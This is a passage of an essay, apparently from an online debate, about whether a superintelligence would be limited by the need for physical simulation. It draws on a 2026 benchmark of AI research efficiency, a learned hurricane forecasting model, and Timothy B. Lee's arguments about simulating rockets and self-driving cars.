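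*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing good judgement can save. One AI model decided which experiments to do and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same for every contestant, wrote and ran the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours on one powerful chip for each of eight research problems. The best expert needed on average 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, so Claude could do in about 17 hours what took the expert 40. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times.

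Jaffe and Sherburn found that this ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Ten more doublings would reduce the 40 hours to about a minute. Some runs would remain, but a superintelligence that needed so few would hardly be "simulation bound". However, extrapolating that far is risky, because the problems were chosen to give quick and clear feedback, and the quality of the models' final results, as opposed to the computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

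### Forecasting hurricanes

Learned models have overtaken simulation at an important task in weather forecasting. Traditional forecasts come from programs that divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate, a few minutes at a time, how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned model uses patterns in past data to predict the weather several hours ahead from the present weather, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast.

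Google DeepMind made its learned hurricane model public in June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consulted it that season. The model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms in 2025 more accurately than the leading physics-based models.

This is good evidence for rhollerith's view that one can predict a system's important features without following it in detail. jacob_cannell could answer that the model still moves forward step by step, and that he counted learned approximations as simulation. But the steps are much longer and the model never solves the equations of air flow, so it is a shortcut by any ordinary standard.

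Google DeepMind's hurricane model couldn't have learned its patterns without physical simulation. DeepMind trained it on data from thousands of past storms and on a reanalysis, which is a complete record of past weather. Weather instruments leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, where hurricanes form, so weather services fill them by combining old measurements with short runs of a physics-based model. New forecasts usually start from a complete picture of the present weather, which comes from a similar mixture of measurement and simulation.

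Physical weather simulations came first, and many predictions that take little computing now draw on their results. A superintelligence could use those results and never run a physical weather model of its own, but it would have no comparable record for a kind of machine that nobody had built.

### Rockets that nobody has flown

Even simulation may not be enough to show how a new machine will behave. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee considers a reader's suggestion that AI could learn to act in the real world as chess programs learn chess, by practising against itself in a simulation, because the real world also follows fixed rules. Lee answers that a program that wins at chess on a computer has won a real game, whereas getting a rocket to fly in a simulator is a different and probably easier problem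 than getting a real one to fly.

Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the makers of a simulator have to decide what to leave out, and to do that well they need to know how rockets fail. For instance, fuel sloshing in its tank can push a rocket off course. Engineers who know this can include sloshing in the simulator, but they could just as well design the tank to prevent it. If they have never thought of it, they are likely to overlook it in both the simulator and the tank design.

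Lee's other example is Waymo, which makes self-driving cars. By 2021 its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. The company needed the real miles to make the simulated ones realistic. Even so, the simulator was weakest where it had to simulate people, such as a police officer directing traffic.

Lee perhaps underrates what a simulation can reveal. A program that calculates how liquids move could show the sloshing to an engineer who had never considered it, as long as the simulated tank contained liquid. Running a simulation can reveal consequences of what its makers already know, but not a fact that nobody supplied, such as that a careless manufacturer's part cracks in the cold.

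Lee directs his argument at simulation, but it applies equally to rhollerith's alternatives. A proof that a rocket will reach orbit starts from a description of the rocket, and if the description omits a cracked part, the proof won't account for it. A superintelligence would still need measurements, though it would draw more conclusions from the same ones and could test materials and components separately instead of launching whole rockets.

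Training an AI with a new method is itself a computation. The code, data and random numbers fully determine the finished model, apart from small irregularities in the hardware, so the obstacle to predicting the model without a training run is the amount of computation the prediction takes. Whether people will find the model useful also depends partly on the people. By contrast, the plans for a new kind of rocket or chip don't contain everything that determines whether it works, such as a crack in one of the rocket's parts, so its first flight or power-up will be an experiment even if a superintelligence designed it.
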